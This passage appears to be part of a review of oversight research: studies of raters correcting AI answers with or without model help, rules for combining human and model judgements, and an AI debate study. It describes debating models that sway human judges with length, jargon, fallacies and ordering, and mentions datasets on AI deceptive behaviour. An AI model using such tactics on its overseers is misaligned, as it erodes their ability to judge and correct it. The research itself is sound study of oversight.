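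Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on Diff-Aware, whose questions Shi and colleagues built from laws and medical sources. The models alone did much better than unaided people on these questions, and people with help did no better than the model helping them, so people gained mainly from the model's knowledge.

On FACTS, showing raters three candidate answers lowered their accuracy by 26.3 points over all 300 questions. The helping models couldn't search the web, although the models tested alone on this dataset could, so Sonnet's candidates came from memory, for questions chosen because they need a search. Raters without help probably looked the answers up, though the study didn't record whether they did. The loss is better evidence of what happens when people trust an assistant that can't check sources than of the effect of candidate answers in general.

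Splitting the task could also mislead raters on such questions. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other Danes. One of three raters without help found him, after nearly ten minutes. When the task was split, Gemini filled in a different starting fact for each rater, and they ended up with three different wrong directors, though one rater had seen the right name along the way. Shi and colleagues picked this example because the help had a large effect, so it doesn't show how often splitting the task misleads raters.

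### Automatic choosing

To use people's corrections, a program has to know when to prefer their answer. Shi and colleagues tried three rules:

- choose whichever side is more confident, after rescaling both sides' confidence to match their past accuracy;
- choose the people when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, as in the fact-checking study;
- estimate each side's chance of being right from both confidence scores, and choose the higher.

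They tested these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, rescaling method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they kept the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, the combined judgements scored on average 0.3 points below the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

This is a strict standard, because nobody knows in advance whether people or the model will do better on a new dataset. Always using the same model is an easier standard to beat. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet's judgements with those of unaided people scored 68.0%, one point above Sonnet alone (67.0%). A perfect chooser between the two scored 79.1%, about twelve points above Sonnet alone.

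The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. When one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers are picked at random, Sonnet stated more confidence in the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the three raters.

As in the fact-checking study, people could not correct errors that a model made with full confidence. When Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts, people could at best tie with it under the first rule, and ties went to the model. The rule therefore discarded 39 correct refusals of unsafe household tasks. With Gemini, one version of the third rule always chose the model's answer, so it lost all 418 corrections that people could have made.

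Using raters who had help didn't improve the combined results. Raters who worked with split tasks felt more confident, so the first rule chose them more often, but the combination scored about 0.5 points lower than with raters who had no help, a difference that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, asking people for their own answer before showing any advice, or showing evidence without a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, showing evidence without a verdict led to more appropriate trust.

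### Who was in each group

The researchers ran the three conditions in separate Prolific studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. The differences between conditions may therefore partly reflect who signed up. On some datasets, a few raters gave most of the judgements. The 1,920 unaided judgements on household robot safety came from 11 raters, about 175 each, while 43 raters worked on the split version.

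The raters with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right, as they would if they were following the model. A weaker group of raters would probably do worse on every kind of item. The help therefore likely caused at least part of the drop in corrections, though the exact size of its effect is uncertain. Shi and colleagues tested candidate answers only with Sonnet and split tasks only with Gemini, so it is unclear which method is better.

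Small mistakes in handling the data can also create an effect of a few points. On FACTS, an early version of the analysis had about seven answers per question in the group without help and about three in the others. A vote among seven people is more reliable than one among three, so help looked worse than it was. On CulturalBench, a program that read raters' answers discarded 25.8% of those from people without help because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from people whose task was split. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of splitting the task. Shi and colleagues found and fixed both problems.

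The raters were not experts in the subjects. Experience helped radiologists resist a wrong AI category, so experts might keep a larger share of their own corrections. But they would also start with more corrections, so they might drop a greater number after reading the model's reasons.

### The earlier study

Xu and colleagues combined human judgements with those of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deceptive behaviour. Their collection had 1,886 items, which 420 Prolific workers answered without help. On the test items, people were right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so always choosing the correct judgement when the two differed would give a score of about 78%, close to the figure in the later study.

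Xu and colleagues' best rule for combining human and AI judgement scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four items out of 952. They estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. In their three datasets on deceptive behaviour, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

The earlier study tested help only on the items where the model was least confident. Showing individual raters two candidate answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, whereas the later study found a large drop. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier study left out the model's confident errors, and its assistant could search the web. Its raters also got few answers right without help, so their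 accuracy had little room to fall.

Splitting the task gave very uneven results in the earlier study. Group accuracy on FACTS rose from 45% to 55%, but that was a gain of only two answers on 20 questions. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from six correct answers out of 12 to one. On the deceptive behaviour items it fell to zero, because GPT-5-mini divided the conversations by topic and left out the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues therefore had the model state the goal first and explain how each part served it. Accuracy didn't collapse on their datasets of this kind.

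Rishub Jain led both studies and was a lead author of the fact-checking study, so the three studies are not independent tests of complementarity.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

Candidate answers all come from one model, which has no incentive to argue against the answer it favours. In AI debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether style can override any such advantage.

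The researchers used 68 written debates about four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side tried to exploit a bias in human judgement by writing at greater length, using technical jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or building its case around the facts it had presented first. The researchers assigned these techniques to the true side as often as to the false one, to separate their influence from the strength of the case. Each of 369 Prolific participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

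The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so a typical long or jargon-filled argument may have less effect.

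After their verdict, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the style or reasoning. In debates with a technique, 55.2% said they had, as did 48.6% in debates without one. These rates give a d' of about 0.17, barely better than guessing. Only 29.6% named the right side, and 11.1% named the right technique.

People who noticed bias were not significantly more accurate about the culprit. Those who correctly identified the side using the technique chose that side less often (47.7%, compared with 63.2% of the others), but both groups were right about half the time. This is possible because the side using the technique was often telling the truth. A judge who marks down an argument for its style will sometimes reject a true one, and only checking the evidence can show whether an argument is true.

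Resisting may also have influenced noticing, because participants, like the Greek teachers, gave their ratings only after their verdicts.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the gap could come from some mysteries being harder than others. The experiment had no group that judged the cases without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped people find the culprit.
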